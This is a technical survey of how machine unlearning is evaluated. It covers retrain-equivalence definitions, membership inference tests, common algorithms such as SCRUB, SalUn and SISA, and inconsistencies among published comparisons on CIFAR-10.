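# Evaluating machine unlearning: benchmarks, common frameworks and comparisons between algorithms

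## What machine unlearning is and what a test of it compares

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Much of the early work responded to privacy law, particularly the European Union's right to be forgotten, under which people can in certain circumstances withdraw consent to the use of their data.

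*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) includes an email in which the UK Biobank, a store of genetic and medical records on half a million people, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Deleting their records from a database is easy, but it doesn't change classifiers already trained on them, and researchers train thousands of classifiers on Biobank records.

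In a common example, a company trains a classifier to estimate age from photographs of faces, and some of the people pictured later ask for deletion. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023), in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, set this task for a public competition. They also explained that removing the files is not enough, because an outsider who can query the model may still be able to work out whether a given person's picture was in the training data.

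### The models and the data

Let $D$ be the whole training set. The photographs to be unlearned form the forget set $S$, and the rest of $D$ is the retain set. A separate test set contains photographs not used in training, so accuracy on it shows how well a model performs on new faces.

A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces the original model from all of $D$. Running $\mathcal{A}$ from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, which the forget set has not influenced. An unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ turns the original model into the unlearned model. Most evaluators use the retrained model as their reference and aim for retrain equivalence, meaning that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a retrained one.

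Exact unlearning reaches that goal completely. Ginart and colleagues defined it as equality in distribution, meaning that the deletion procedure must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Retraining is itself a trivial exact method for any learning algorithm, so for them the difficulty was computational. For deep neural networks, the only known exact methods still involve retraining at least part of the system. An engineer can split the data among several sub-models and retrain only those that used the deleted examples, but this saves no computation when the forget set is spread across all of them. Approximate unlearning takes less computation but usually comes without a guarantee, so it is the kind that needs testing.

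### The (ε, δ) definition

How close is close enough? Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, gave a definition in the form that most of the field now uses. An algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, for a given $D$, $S$ and $\mathcal{A}$, if for every set $R$ of possible models

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

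$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

For any collection of models, such as all those that classify one particular photograph with more than 90% confidence, unlearning and retraining must produce a model in that collection about equally often, up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and a small allowance $\delta$. If retraining does so 20% of the time, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, then unlearning must do so between about 18% and 22% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the permitted factor is already 2.7. Unlearning is exact when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero.

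The bound applies to every possible collection, so it also applies to every test that sorts models into "unlearned" and "retrained", because each such test picks out a collection. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) states the guarantee in terms of an adversary, who can infer little more from the unlearned model than from a fully retrained one. For deep networks, $\varepsilon$ is generally not known from theory, and evaluators estimate it from the error rates of attacks.

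The formula comes from differential privacy, a stricter standard that limits the influence of every training example, not only those in the forget set. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a differentially private model needs no unlearning because it never depended much on any one example, but that it is usually less accurate. Their version of the definition had to hold for every data set and every example in it. Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately fixed one data set and one forget set, which makes their definition weaker but testable. A good score under it is evidence only about that deletion request, and the same algorithm could do worse on another.

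### Why distributions and not two models

Two models retrained on the same data with different random seeds will differ, because the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A tester who compares one unlearned model with one retrained model therefore cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the forget set. To address this, the tester can repeat both procedures many times and compare the two distributions of results.

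Measuring the distance between weights can fail as a test of unlearning, although it would be simpler. Guo and colleagues showed this with a linear model in which each training example has a feature of its own. The weight on that feature is zero if the example was absent from training and non-zero if it was present. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to a tiny non-zero value brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who reads the weight can still tell that the example was used in training.

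Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's weights cannot prove it has unlearned a person's data, even if they are identical to the weights of a model trained without that data. Each training step uses an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can give almost the same average. A dishonest operator could therefore write a training log that leaves out the deleted person's data and still ends at the unchanged original model. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that only an audit of the procedure can establish it.

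Comparing distributions partly answers this objection, since the tester runs the procedure many times instead of inspecting one result. But it cannot show that a company ran the procedure on its own model. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite criticism from earlier work, that retraining with different settings gives a different distribution, so a tester may rate a sound method poorly because it doesn't match one particular way of retraining.

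### What a tester has to weigh

An evaluation has to cover forgetting quality (how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one on the forget set), utility (how well it still performs on retained and unseen data) and efficiency, because it is easy to achieve any two without the third. Retraining forgets perfectly and keeps the model useful, but saves no time. Leaving the original model unchanged takes no time and preserves its accuracy, but forgets nothing. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) observed in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* that replacing all the weights with a constant trivially satisfies the forgetting condition, but makes the model useless.

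The standard measure of utility is accuracy on the retain and test sets, and the standard measure of efficiency is running time as a share of retraining time. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) timed several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. Fine-tuning took 6% of the retraining time, while a method that adds carefully shaped noise to the weights took 90%, so there is little reason to use it instead of retraining.

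Forgetting quality is harder to measure, because lower accuracy on the forget set, the data to be forgotten, is not always better. Suppose an age classifier gets 99% of its training photographs right, and 100 people, with one photograph each, then withdraw. The company retrains the model without their photographs, and it still gets 85 of the 100 right, because it learns enough about ageing from the remaining faces to classify most people it hasn't seen. The target for an unlearned model is therefore 85%. A model that scores 99% on the forget set has an accuracy gap of 14 points. One that scores 0% has a gap of 85 points, even though it may look as if it has forgotten the photographs most thoroughly.

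The accuracy an unlearned network should have on the forget set depends on which data was removed. When Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the retrained network still classified 94.8% of the removed pictures correctly, about the same as its 94.3% on the test set. When Jia and colleagues removed a whole class, the retrained network had no examples of that class to learn from and classified none of its pictures correctly, so the correct score was 0%.

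### Membership inference

Overshooting matters because it can reveal whose data was deleted. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to tell whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest attacks use the loss, which training reduces and which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the right answer. Models tend to have lower loss on examples they trained on, so the attacker picks a threshold and guesses that any example with a loss below it was in the training data.

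Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, scored such attackers by their true positive rate minus their false positive rate, so blind guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The simplest attacker guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the example correctly. Yeom and colleagues proved that this attacker's score equals the average gap between the model's accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data.

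In a test of unlearning, the attacker has to distinguish deleted examples from ones that were never in the training data. In the invented classifier example, each version of the classifier gets 85% of unseen photographs right.

- If it scores 99% on the deleted photographs, the attacker guesses "deleted" whenever the model is right. On an equal mix of deleted and unseen photographs, 57% of the guesses are correct.
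- If it scores 0%, the attacker guesses "deleted" whenever the model is wrong. That catches every deleted photograph and wrongly accuses only 15% of the others, so 92.5% of the guesses are correct.
- At 85% the attacker does no better than a coin.

Kurmanji and colleagues saw the same thing in a real network. They removed 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of one class and trained an attacker on the model's losses, counting 50% accuracy as successful unlearning. The attacker reached 65% against the original model and 54% against the retrained one. It reached 78% against their own algorithm, SCRUB, which pushes error on the forget set as high as it can, so the deleted pictures were easier to spot than in the original model. Golatkar and colleagues call this a "Streisand effect", because attempts to hide something draw attention to it.

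Neither an accuracy match nor a failed attack proves that a model has forgotten. An unlearned model and a retrained one could each classify 85 of 100 photographs correctly but get a different 15 wrong, and so disagree on 30. Later attacks address this by fitting a separate rule to each example. Yeom and colleagues built a training procedure that hides information in a network about which examples it was trained on, with very little loss of accuracy. An attacker who has the key can recover this information, but an attack that applies an ordinary threshold to the loss may not.

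### The algorithms that recur

Most comparisons on classifiers involve the same handful of methods, all of which start from the original model.

Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set for a few passes, in the hope that what the network learned from the forget set will fade. Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss. Random relabelling gives the forget set's examples random wrong labels and trains the network on them.

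NegGrad+ uses gradient descent to lower the loss on the retain set and gradient ascent to raise it on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues introduced it as a stronger baseline than gradient ascent alone, which tends to ruin the model's performance on other data. They also proposed SCRUB, which keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trains a second copy to match the teacher's output probabilities on the retain set and depart from them on the forget set. For privacy, a variant of SCRUB returns to an earlier checkpoint where the error on the forget set was about as high as on comparable unseen data. In the experiment above, this lowered the attacker's success rate from 78% to 59%.

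SalUn, from Fan and colleagues, finds the half of the weights to which the forget-set loss is most sensitive and freezes the rest. It then applies random relabelling to the sensitive half while continuing to train on the retain set. Sparsity-based fine-tuning, from Jia and colleagues, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives the unimportant ones towards zero. They based this on a bound they derived for gradient ascent, in which the distance from the retrained model shrinks as more weights are zero.

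Fan and colleagues compared five of these methods by using each to remove a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The fourth column gives the share of the forget set that an attacker judged not to be in the training data.

| Method | Forget-set accuracy | Test accuracy | Taken for unseen | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.8% | 94.3% | 12.9% | 43.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 2.4 |
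| Gradient ascent | 99.3% | 94.0% | 1.7% | 0.1 |
| Random relabelling | 92.4% | 92.8% | 37.4% | 2.6 |
| Sparsity-based fine-tuning | 95.8% | 91.6% | 9.8% | 2.4 |
| SalUn | 97.2% | 93.9% | 14.4% | 2.7 |

In every column except time, the best method is the one closest to the retrained model. Random relabelling is within 2.4 points of that target on forget-set accuracy but 24 points away on the attacker's results. Sparsity-based fine-tuning comes closest on forget-set accuracy but loses the most on the test set. SalUn has the smallest average gap, though these figures come from its inventors. Results also depend on the settings. Jia and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SalUn, ran plain fine-tuning on the same data with the same kind of network and the same share of deletions, and got 93.2% on the forget set. Their retrained model scored 94.6%, so fine-tuning lowered forget-set accuracy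 too far in their experiment, while it barely changed it in the other.

### What people want unlearning for

Retrain equivalence suits privacy best, because a person who withdraws their data wants to be in the position of someone whose data the company never used. Retraining the model without that data would put them in that position.

When unlearning is used to correct bad data, the owner wants the model to stop making the resulting mistakes, and may not care whether an attacker can detect the deletion. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels on 50 pictures from each of two classes, trained a network on the result, and then asked each algorithm to unlearn the mislabelled pictures. On the test images, the original model confused the two classes 92 times, the retrained model 18 times and SCRUB about 20 times. Fine-tuning left 79 of the mistakes in place. For removing harmful biases, Kurmanji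 and colleagues wanted the highest possible error on the forget set, which counts as a failure when the goal is privacy.

The third use is removing harmful knowledge or abilities, such as an image generator's ability to produce nudity or a language model's knowledge of how to make a weapon. Such knowledge seldom corresponds to a clear list of training examples, so it can be unclear what a retrained model should leave out. Developers may also be tempted to settle for output suppression, which stops a model from showing what it has learned but doesn't necessarily remove it. Golatkar and colleagues described a digit recogniser whose owner deletes the output for "9", so that it labels every picture of a 9 as some other digit. The network may still hold everything it learned about nines, and someone with access to the weights could extract it.

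## Why early methods did not carry over to deep networks

The first unlearning methods were for models simple enough that a programmer could calculate each training example's contribution. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) rewrote learning algorithms to depend on the training data only through a small number of stored sums. To delete an example, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model.

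A simple spam filter, for instance, needs only counts, such as the number of spam emails and how many of them contain the word "prize". If 300 of 1,000 spam emails contain it, the estimated probability of that word in spam is 300/1,000. Deleting one of those 300 emails changes the estimate to 299/999, exactly what retraining would give. Cao and Yang applied the method to Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, which took more than a day to retrain and less than a second to update.

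This works when the algorithm determines all its sums before it starts. In k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns points to the nearest centre and then moves the centres, the sums in each round depend on the previous round, so deleting a point can affect every later round. For such algorithms, Cao and Yang subtracted the point from the final sums and ran the algorithm until it converged again. For a detector of malicious PDFs, this took 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 42 for retraining. They counted the result as complete if retraining could have produced it from some initial state. This is weaker than equality in distribution, because retraining might produce that result only very rarely.

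### Newton steps and convexity

Guo and colleagues found a way to remove examples from linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Training ends at the weights $w^*$ that minimize the loss on the whole training set, so the gradient (slope) of the loss is zero there. Without the deleted example, the loss has a small gradient at $w^*$, and its minimum is a short distance away. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction, so it can be used to estimate how far away the new minimum is. Guo and colleagues move the weights by $H^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient. This is one step of Newton's method, and it reaches the new minimum exactly if the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression.

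For other convex losses a little slope remains after the step, but it has a limit:

$$\|\nabla L(w^-; D')\| \;\le\; \gamma (n-1)\,\|H^{-1}\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}$$

Here $w^-$ is the new weights, $D'$ is the retain set and $n$ is the original number of examples. $C$ limits the gradient of any one example's loss, $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature can change, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.

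The second inequality requires convexity. A convex loss never curves downwards, and the penalty adds a curvature of $\lambda(n-1)$ in every direction, so the total curvature is at least $\lambda(n-1)$. Dividing by this curvature gives a step no longer than $2C/(\lambda(n-1))$, and squaring this gives the right-hand side. For logistic regression the bound is $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, which is about 0.01 with a million examples and $\lambda = 0.01$. The penalised loss also has only one minimum, so a small remaining slope means the weights are close to the retrained ones.

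Even a small remainder can reveal the deleted example, so Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss during training to mask it. Each deletion adds to the remainder, and when the random term can no longer mask it, the operator has to retrain. On a scene-recognition task with a million images, the method allowed more than 10,000 deletions before retraining but lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. However, the classifier was a linear layer on top of a network already trained on public images, and the method could delete examples only from the linear layer.

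Later theory gives more precise results for linear models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that the error for logistic regression with $p$ weights scales as $p^{-0.5}$ after one Newton step and $p^{-1.5}$ after two. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) covers cases where the retrained model is far from the original, but its example of a model that meets all the assumptions is still regression with a linear model.

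### What breaks in a deep network

The loss of a deep network is not convex. In some directions it is flat or curves downwards. Dividing by a curvature near zero gives a very large step, and dividing by a negative curvature can send the weights towards a peak instead of a valley. The bound above fails because there is no longer a minimum curvature to divide by. The loss also has many valleys, and retraining may end in a different one. The proofs in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) should extend to some non-convex losses if the new minimum stays in the same valley as the old one and the loss is strongly convex there, but this is hard to check without retraining.

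Training is also a long series of small updates, each starting from the weights left by the last. An engineer could record the updates that came from one person's photograph and subtract them later, but the photograph would still affect the model because it had changed the starting weights for every later update. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) give this as one reason unlearning is hard. They add that the error in Cao and Yang's approach can grow without limit unless the number of rounds is small, and deep networks need many.

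A penalised convex model has a single retrained version for unlearning to match, but the result of retraining a deep network varies with the random seed, so the target is a distribution of models. Even fixing the seed may not make the result repeatable, because parallel threads on the hardware can finish in a different order each time.

Networks can also memorise single examples. Golatkar and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified all 100 of the CIFAR-10 pictures they later deleted, while networks retrained without those pictures got about 19% of them wrong. Unusual examples are harder to remove even from a linear model. When Guo and colleagues ranked handwritten 3s and 8s by the size of the correction each one needed, the oddly shaped digits needed the largest. The bound still limits how much an odd example can matter in their setting, but there is no such limit for a deep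 network.

The last obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has one entry for each pair of weights and which the Newton step requires inverting. For a linear classifier of 28-by-28-pixel digits, the Hessian has about 600,000 entries. For ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, it has more than 100 trillion and would take roughly 500 terabytes of memory to store.

### SISA

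Bourtoule and colleagues avoided these problems with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). SISA limits in advance how far an example's influence can spread, instead of calculating that influence.

1. Split the training data at random into shards, and train a separate network on each, with no exchange of updates between them.
2. Split each shard into slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a checkpoint of the weights before each new slice.
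3. To classify a new example, take a majority vote of the networks.
4. To delete an example, find its shard and slice, return to the checkpoint from before that slice, and retrain that one network from there without the example.

SISA unlearning is exact because the operator discards every set of weights that the deleted example influenced. But the reference is a SISA system retrained on the retain set, rather than a single network trained on all of that set.

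Suppose 100,000 images are split into 20 shards of 5,000, with a separate network trained on each. Deleting one image means retraining one network on the remaining 4,999 images in its shard, or about 5% of the data, and slicing can reduce the average retraining time by up to another third. If 20 requests arrive together and fall at random across the shards, the expected share of the data to retrain on is about $1-(1-1/20)^{20}$, or 64%. In the worst case, each request falls in a different shard, so all 20 networks need retraining and sharding saves no work. With 60 random requests, the expected share is 95%, which is consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the gains end at about three requests per shard.

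SISA compares better with full retraining when the operator must act on each request immediately. Handling 20 requests one after another takes about as much computation as one full retraining, whereas without shards the operator would have to retrain fully 20 times.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues achieved a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two points. On the much harder ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times. A single network's top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among its five best guesses) was 92.9%, and SISA's was on average about 16 points lower. With 20 shards, each network is trained on only about 64 pictures of each class. Averaging the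 networks' confidence scores instead of counting votes reduced the gap to about 12 points. Starting from a network pretrained on public data also helped. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the drop with 10 shards was about 4 points when only the best guess counted.

SISA doesn't help the owner of a model that was already trained without it. In an ordinary network, each example may have influenced every weight, and there are no separate parts to retrain. The owner would have to retrain from scratch with shards, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Researchers still build on the method. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to deleting a whole class, a request that would affect every shard if each one held some of that class.

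### Fisher scrubbing

Golatkar and colleagues wanted a method for existing networks. They began with an idealised case in which the loss is quadratic and training follows the gradient continuously. They proved that, in this case, a single formula turns the original model into the retrained one. Once training has converged, the formula reduces to a Newton step.

For a real network, they replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to each weight. Even that was too large to store, so they kept only its diagonal, one number per weight. The diagonal was too crude for a Newton step, so they dropped the step and kept only the random noise. Weights that matter little to the retain set get the most noise, and a weight with 10,000 times the Fisher value of another gets a tenth as much noise. This is the slow, noise-adding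 method in Jia and colleagues' comparison.

Without a Newton step, the method works only if the original weights are already close to the retrained ones. Golatkar and colleagues assumed that the forget set is small, that the loss is roughly quadratic nearby, and that training is stable, meaning that two runs with the same seed reach similar weights with or without the forget set. They tested the method on a small convolutional network pretrained on similar images. After they deleted 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network's error on them was 23.3%, fairly close to the retrained model's 19.3%. But its error rose from 14.4% to 19.8% on the test set and from zero to 8% on the retain set.

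They also calculated an upper limit on the information about the 100 pictures that remained in the weights. The limit was about 33,000 nats, or 48,000 bits. A tester needs only one bit to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one, so a limit that high guarantees nothing in practice.

### Certified methods for deep networks

In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) changed the Newton step in two ways to bound its error without convexity. They added a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Enough damping makes the Hessian positive in every direction, even where the loss curves downwards, as *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. Zhang and colleagues also kept the weights within a fixed distance of zero during training, which limits how far apart the original and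 retrained models can be. They then added noise in proportion to the error bound to obtain the certificate.

More damping shortens the step, until the weights hardly move and the basic bound approaches the greatest possible distance between any two permitted models. The original model meets that limit without any unlearning. On CIFAR-10, raising the damping from 0 to 10,000 lowered the bound from about 35,000 to 44, but the actual distance from the retrained model fell only from 26.5 to 26.2. The unlearned network scored 87.8% on the forget set, compared with 88.0% for the original and 82.7% for the retrained one. Fisher scrubbing left the score at 88.0%.

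Zhang and colleagues tested networks up to the size of ResNet-18, but their certificate depends on constants that bound how fast the gradient and curvature can change. Calculating these constants is impractical for a real network, so the researchers set them by hand and acknowledged that the certified level is imprecise. They also could not make ε very small without losing accuracy.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, point out that earlier certificates for non-convex losses all require a smooth loss, so the network's activation functions must be smooth too. ResNet-18 normally uses ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so the network does not strictly meet this requirement.

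Their own method makes no assumptions about the loss. It first shrinks the weights if they exceed a set size, then fine-tunes on the retain set, limiting the size of the gradient and adding noise at each step. The procedure can start from the original model or from a model that never saw the forget set. The initial shrinking limits how far apart these two models can be, the gradient limit controls how much further they can drift, and the noise gradually hides the difference. The method guarantees that the two results are hard to tell apart, so the reference is a retrained model that has been through the same noisy procedure, rather than an ordinary one.

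Koloskova and colleagues reached ε = 1, a much stricter level, but on very small networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 run they plotted, the noisy phase reduced accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary fine-tuning then restored it. Accuracy took 23 passes through the data to return to 50%, compared with 30 for retraining. For a larger test, they froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images and unlearned only from a three-layer network on top. On CIFAR-100, this took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, only slightly fewer than the 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never got above 20% in 50 passes, even at a much looser ε of 50.

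The method is expected to be difficult to apply to larger networks because it adds noise to every weight. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, lists several other approaches, including linear approximations of the network and Newton updates to only the most important weights, but still describes non-convexity as a key barrier.

Most methods for deep networks, including fine-tuning, SCRUB and SalUn, therefore come with no guarantee, so the evidence that they work has to come from experiments.

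## Why results published before 2024 could not be compared

Before 2024, most evidence about unlearning methods came from the researchers who invented them, who each chose their own data, measures and competing methods. Some reported accuracy on the forget set, others the distance from a retrained model, and others the error rate of a membership inference attack. When Pedregosa and Triantafillou announced their unlearning competition in June 2023, they wrote that "we are unable to make direct comparisons between different unlearning methods".

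Five influential papers illustrate the problem. Three introduced Fisher scrubbing, SCRUB and SalUn. The fourth, *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022), proposed a new test and two simple methods. The fifth, *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2023), introduced a method usually called Bad Teacher. It trains a copy of the original model to imitate the original on retained data and to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set.

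| Paper | Data and deletions | Networks | Measures of forgetting | Rivals | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golatkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, celebrity faces; one class or 100 of its images | Small convolutional network | Forget-set error, relearning time, confidence, bound on remaining information | Fine-tuning, gradient ascent, random relabelling, hiding the class | Slightly raised learning rate for fine-tuning |
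| Goel and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100; one class, random images or mislabelled images | ResNets of 20 to 110 layers | Mistakes specific to the deleted data, membership inference | Fisher scrubbing and three other published methods | Rivals' published code |
| Kurmanji and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, celebrity faces; one class, some of its images or mislabelled images | ResNet-18, VGG-16, small convolutional network | Forget-set error, confusion between classes, two membership attacks | Fine-tuning, NegGrad+, Fisher scrubbing and a successor, Goel's two methods, Bad Teacher | SCRUB, NegGrad+ and Bad Teacher tuned for high forget-set error |
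| Chundawat and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, seizure recordings, phone-sensor data; a class, a subclass, one person or 50–100 samples | ResNets, vision transformer, four others | Forget-set accuracy, membership inference, two output distances, a new score called ZRF | Two other published methods | One pass, using 30% of the retain set |
| Fan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, two other image sets; one class or a random 10–50% | ResNet-18, VGG-16, Swin transformer | Gaps from retraining in forget-set accuracy and membership inference | Fine-tuning, gradient ascent, random relabelling, sparsity-based fine-tuning, three others | A search range for each method |

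All five papers used CIFAR-10 or part of it, and all reported accuracy or error on the forget set. But the forget sets ranged from ten images to half the training set, and the papers had few baselines in common. Neither Chundawat et al. nor Fan et al. tested any method proposed in the other four papers. No experiment in the five papers includes both SCRUB and SalUn.

Researchers got different results even when they ran the same method on the same task. Three teams used fine-tuning to remove one class of CIFAR-10, a task for which the correct forget-set error is 100%. Kurmanji and colleagues got 0%, Golatkar and colleagues 10%, and Fan and colleagues 32%.

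Results for Fisher scrubbing varied even more. In its inventors' tests, the scrubbed network misclassified every picture of the deleted class. Goel and colleagues ran the published code on a small five-class subset of CIFAR-10, and the network still recognised 94.6% of the deleted class, compared with 92.3% before unlearning. The smaller dataset or the noise setting may explain the difference, but it is hard to know without a shared set-up.

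Chundawat and colleagues reported that when they used Bad Teacher to remove a CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, accuracy on retained data was 78.5%, against 78.3% for retraining. Kurmanji and colleagues found that Bad Teacher raised the error on retained data from zero to 11%. No code was available, so they wrote their own version, which they tuned for the highest possible error on the forget set. Chundawat and colleagues had warned against this because of the Streisand effect, in which unusually high error on the forgotten data can reveal that it was removed.

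### Measures based on accuracy

A network can have the same forget-set accuracy as one retrained without the forget set, yet have forgotten almost nothing. Golatkar and colleagues hid a CIFAR-10 class by deleting its output from the last layer. The network's error was then 100% on the deleted class, 0% on the retain set and 21.0% on the test set, compared with 100%, 0% and 21.1% for the retrained network. Judged by these errors, hiding the class works as well as retraining, even though it leaves every other weight in the network unchanged.

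*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests how much information about deleted classes remains in such networks. After an unlearning method called Boundary Shrink, accuracy on each of ten deleted classes was 10% or less. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features, still recognised between 36% and 78% of each class. These figures should be compared with results from a retrained network, where a probe would also have some success because features learned from other classes carry over.

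The accuracy gap allows for the fact that zero is often the wrong target, but its size depends on the data. If a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly and is left unchanged after a request to delete a random tenth of them, the gap is about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and about 36 on Tiny ImageNet, which is harder. SalUn reduced the gap by about half on CIFAR-10, to 2.4 points, and by about three-quarters on Tiny ImageNet, to 8.6 points. Comparing only the final gaps would therefore make SalUn look more effective on CIFAR-10, even though it removed a larger share of the initial gap on Tiny ImageNet.

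Fan and colleagues also combined the gaps from the retrained network in forget-set, retain-set and test accuracy and in membership inference into one "average gap". This average treats higher accuracy than the retrained network's as just as bad as lower accuracy. When they removed a whole class, SalUn and sparsity-based fine-tuning tied at 0.56 points, although almost all of SalUn's gap came from being 2.1 points more accurate on the test set, while most of sparsity-based fine-tuning's gap came from being 2.1 points less accurate on the retain set. Measurements from the 2023 competition later showed that accuracy gaps track forgetting quality poorly.

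### Distances between models

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x)$$

A small network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Its neurons use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights into the neurons are 1 and −2, and the weights out of them are 3 and 5, so the full list is (1, −2, 3, 5). If the two neurons swap places and keep their connections, the list becomes (−2, 1, 5, 3), but the output is the same for every input. The distance between the two lists is about 5.1, almost as large as the distance from either one to a network whose weights are all zero (6.2). A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ possible orders. An unlearned network keeps the original model's order, while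 a network retrained with a new random seed has a different one, so a large distance between them may have nothing to do with the forget set.

A small distance between two networks' weights can be just as misleading. Goel and colleagues proved that two networks can have arbitrarily close weights and almost the same test error, yet differ enormously in fairness and in robustness to small changes in the input. Their two networks are identical except for one first-layer weight, which is zero in one and a tiny number ε in the other. This weight applies to a feature that is zero for most examples but points to the wrong answer for a small minority. Later layers amplify the feature, so if ε is 0.001 and nine of them each multiply it by ten, it reaches the output a million times larger than it started. The second network then gets the whole minority wrong, and an attacker can change its answer on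 almost any example by slightly altering that feature. The construction shows that close weights don't guarantee similar behavior, but it is artificial, so it doesn't show how often real unlearning fails this way.

Comparing outputs avoids the problem of neuron order, but the result depends on the distance measure chosen. Chundawat and colleagues deleted rocket pictures from a network that sorts images into 20 broad categories. They reported a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.04 between the unlearned and retrained networks' output probabilities on those pictures, and concluded that the two were very close. This measure runs from zero, for identical probabilities, to about 0.69. They also reported an average straight-line distance of 0.67 in the same experiment, out of a maximum of 1.41, which doesn't look close. Under the usual definitions, a distance of 0.67 implies a divergence of at least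 0.11, so at least one of the figures must be on some other scale.

Outputs can also match while internal representations differ. *RULER* (2026) reports that a version of Bad Teacher passed output-based tests on tabular data at three sizes of forget set. But when the forget set was 1% of the data, the method pushed the deleted records' internal representations further from those of the retained records than any of four other methods did.

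Chundawat and colleagues proposed the ZRF score to avoid retraining. It is one minus the average divergence between the unlearned network's outputs on the forget set and those of a randomly initialised network. They said the ideal score is whatever a retrained model would get. When they deleted pictures of babies, the retrained network scored 0.87, the original 0.84 and Bad Teacher 0.98, so the original was closer to the ideal than Bad Teacher was. Bad Teacher also trains a network to imitate random outputs, which directly raises its ZRF score.

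### Membership attacks and relearning

Researchers used the name "membership inference" for several different scores. Kurmanji and colleagues reported the attacker's accuracy. Fan and colleagues reported the share of the forget set that the attacker classified as unseen data. Chundawat and colleagues reported the share classified as training data, and counted lower as better. In their rocket experiment, this share was 52% for the retrained network and zero for Bad Teacher, which they treated as a success despite the 52-point difference from retraining.

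Average attack accuracy can also look safe when some individuals are exposed. Suppose an attacker faces 1,000 deleted and 1,000 unseen pictures, identifies ten of the deleted ones with certainty and guesses the rest. The attacker's expected accuracy is 50.25%, so close to chance that unlearning appears successful, even though ten people have been exposed. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) argues that weak attacks had made unlearning methods seem more private than they were.

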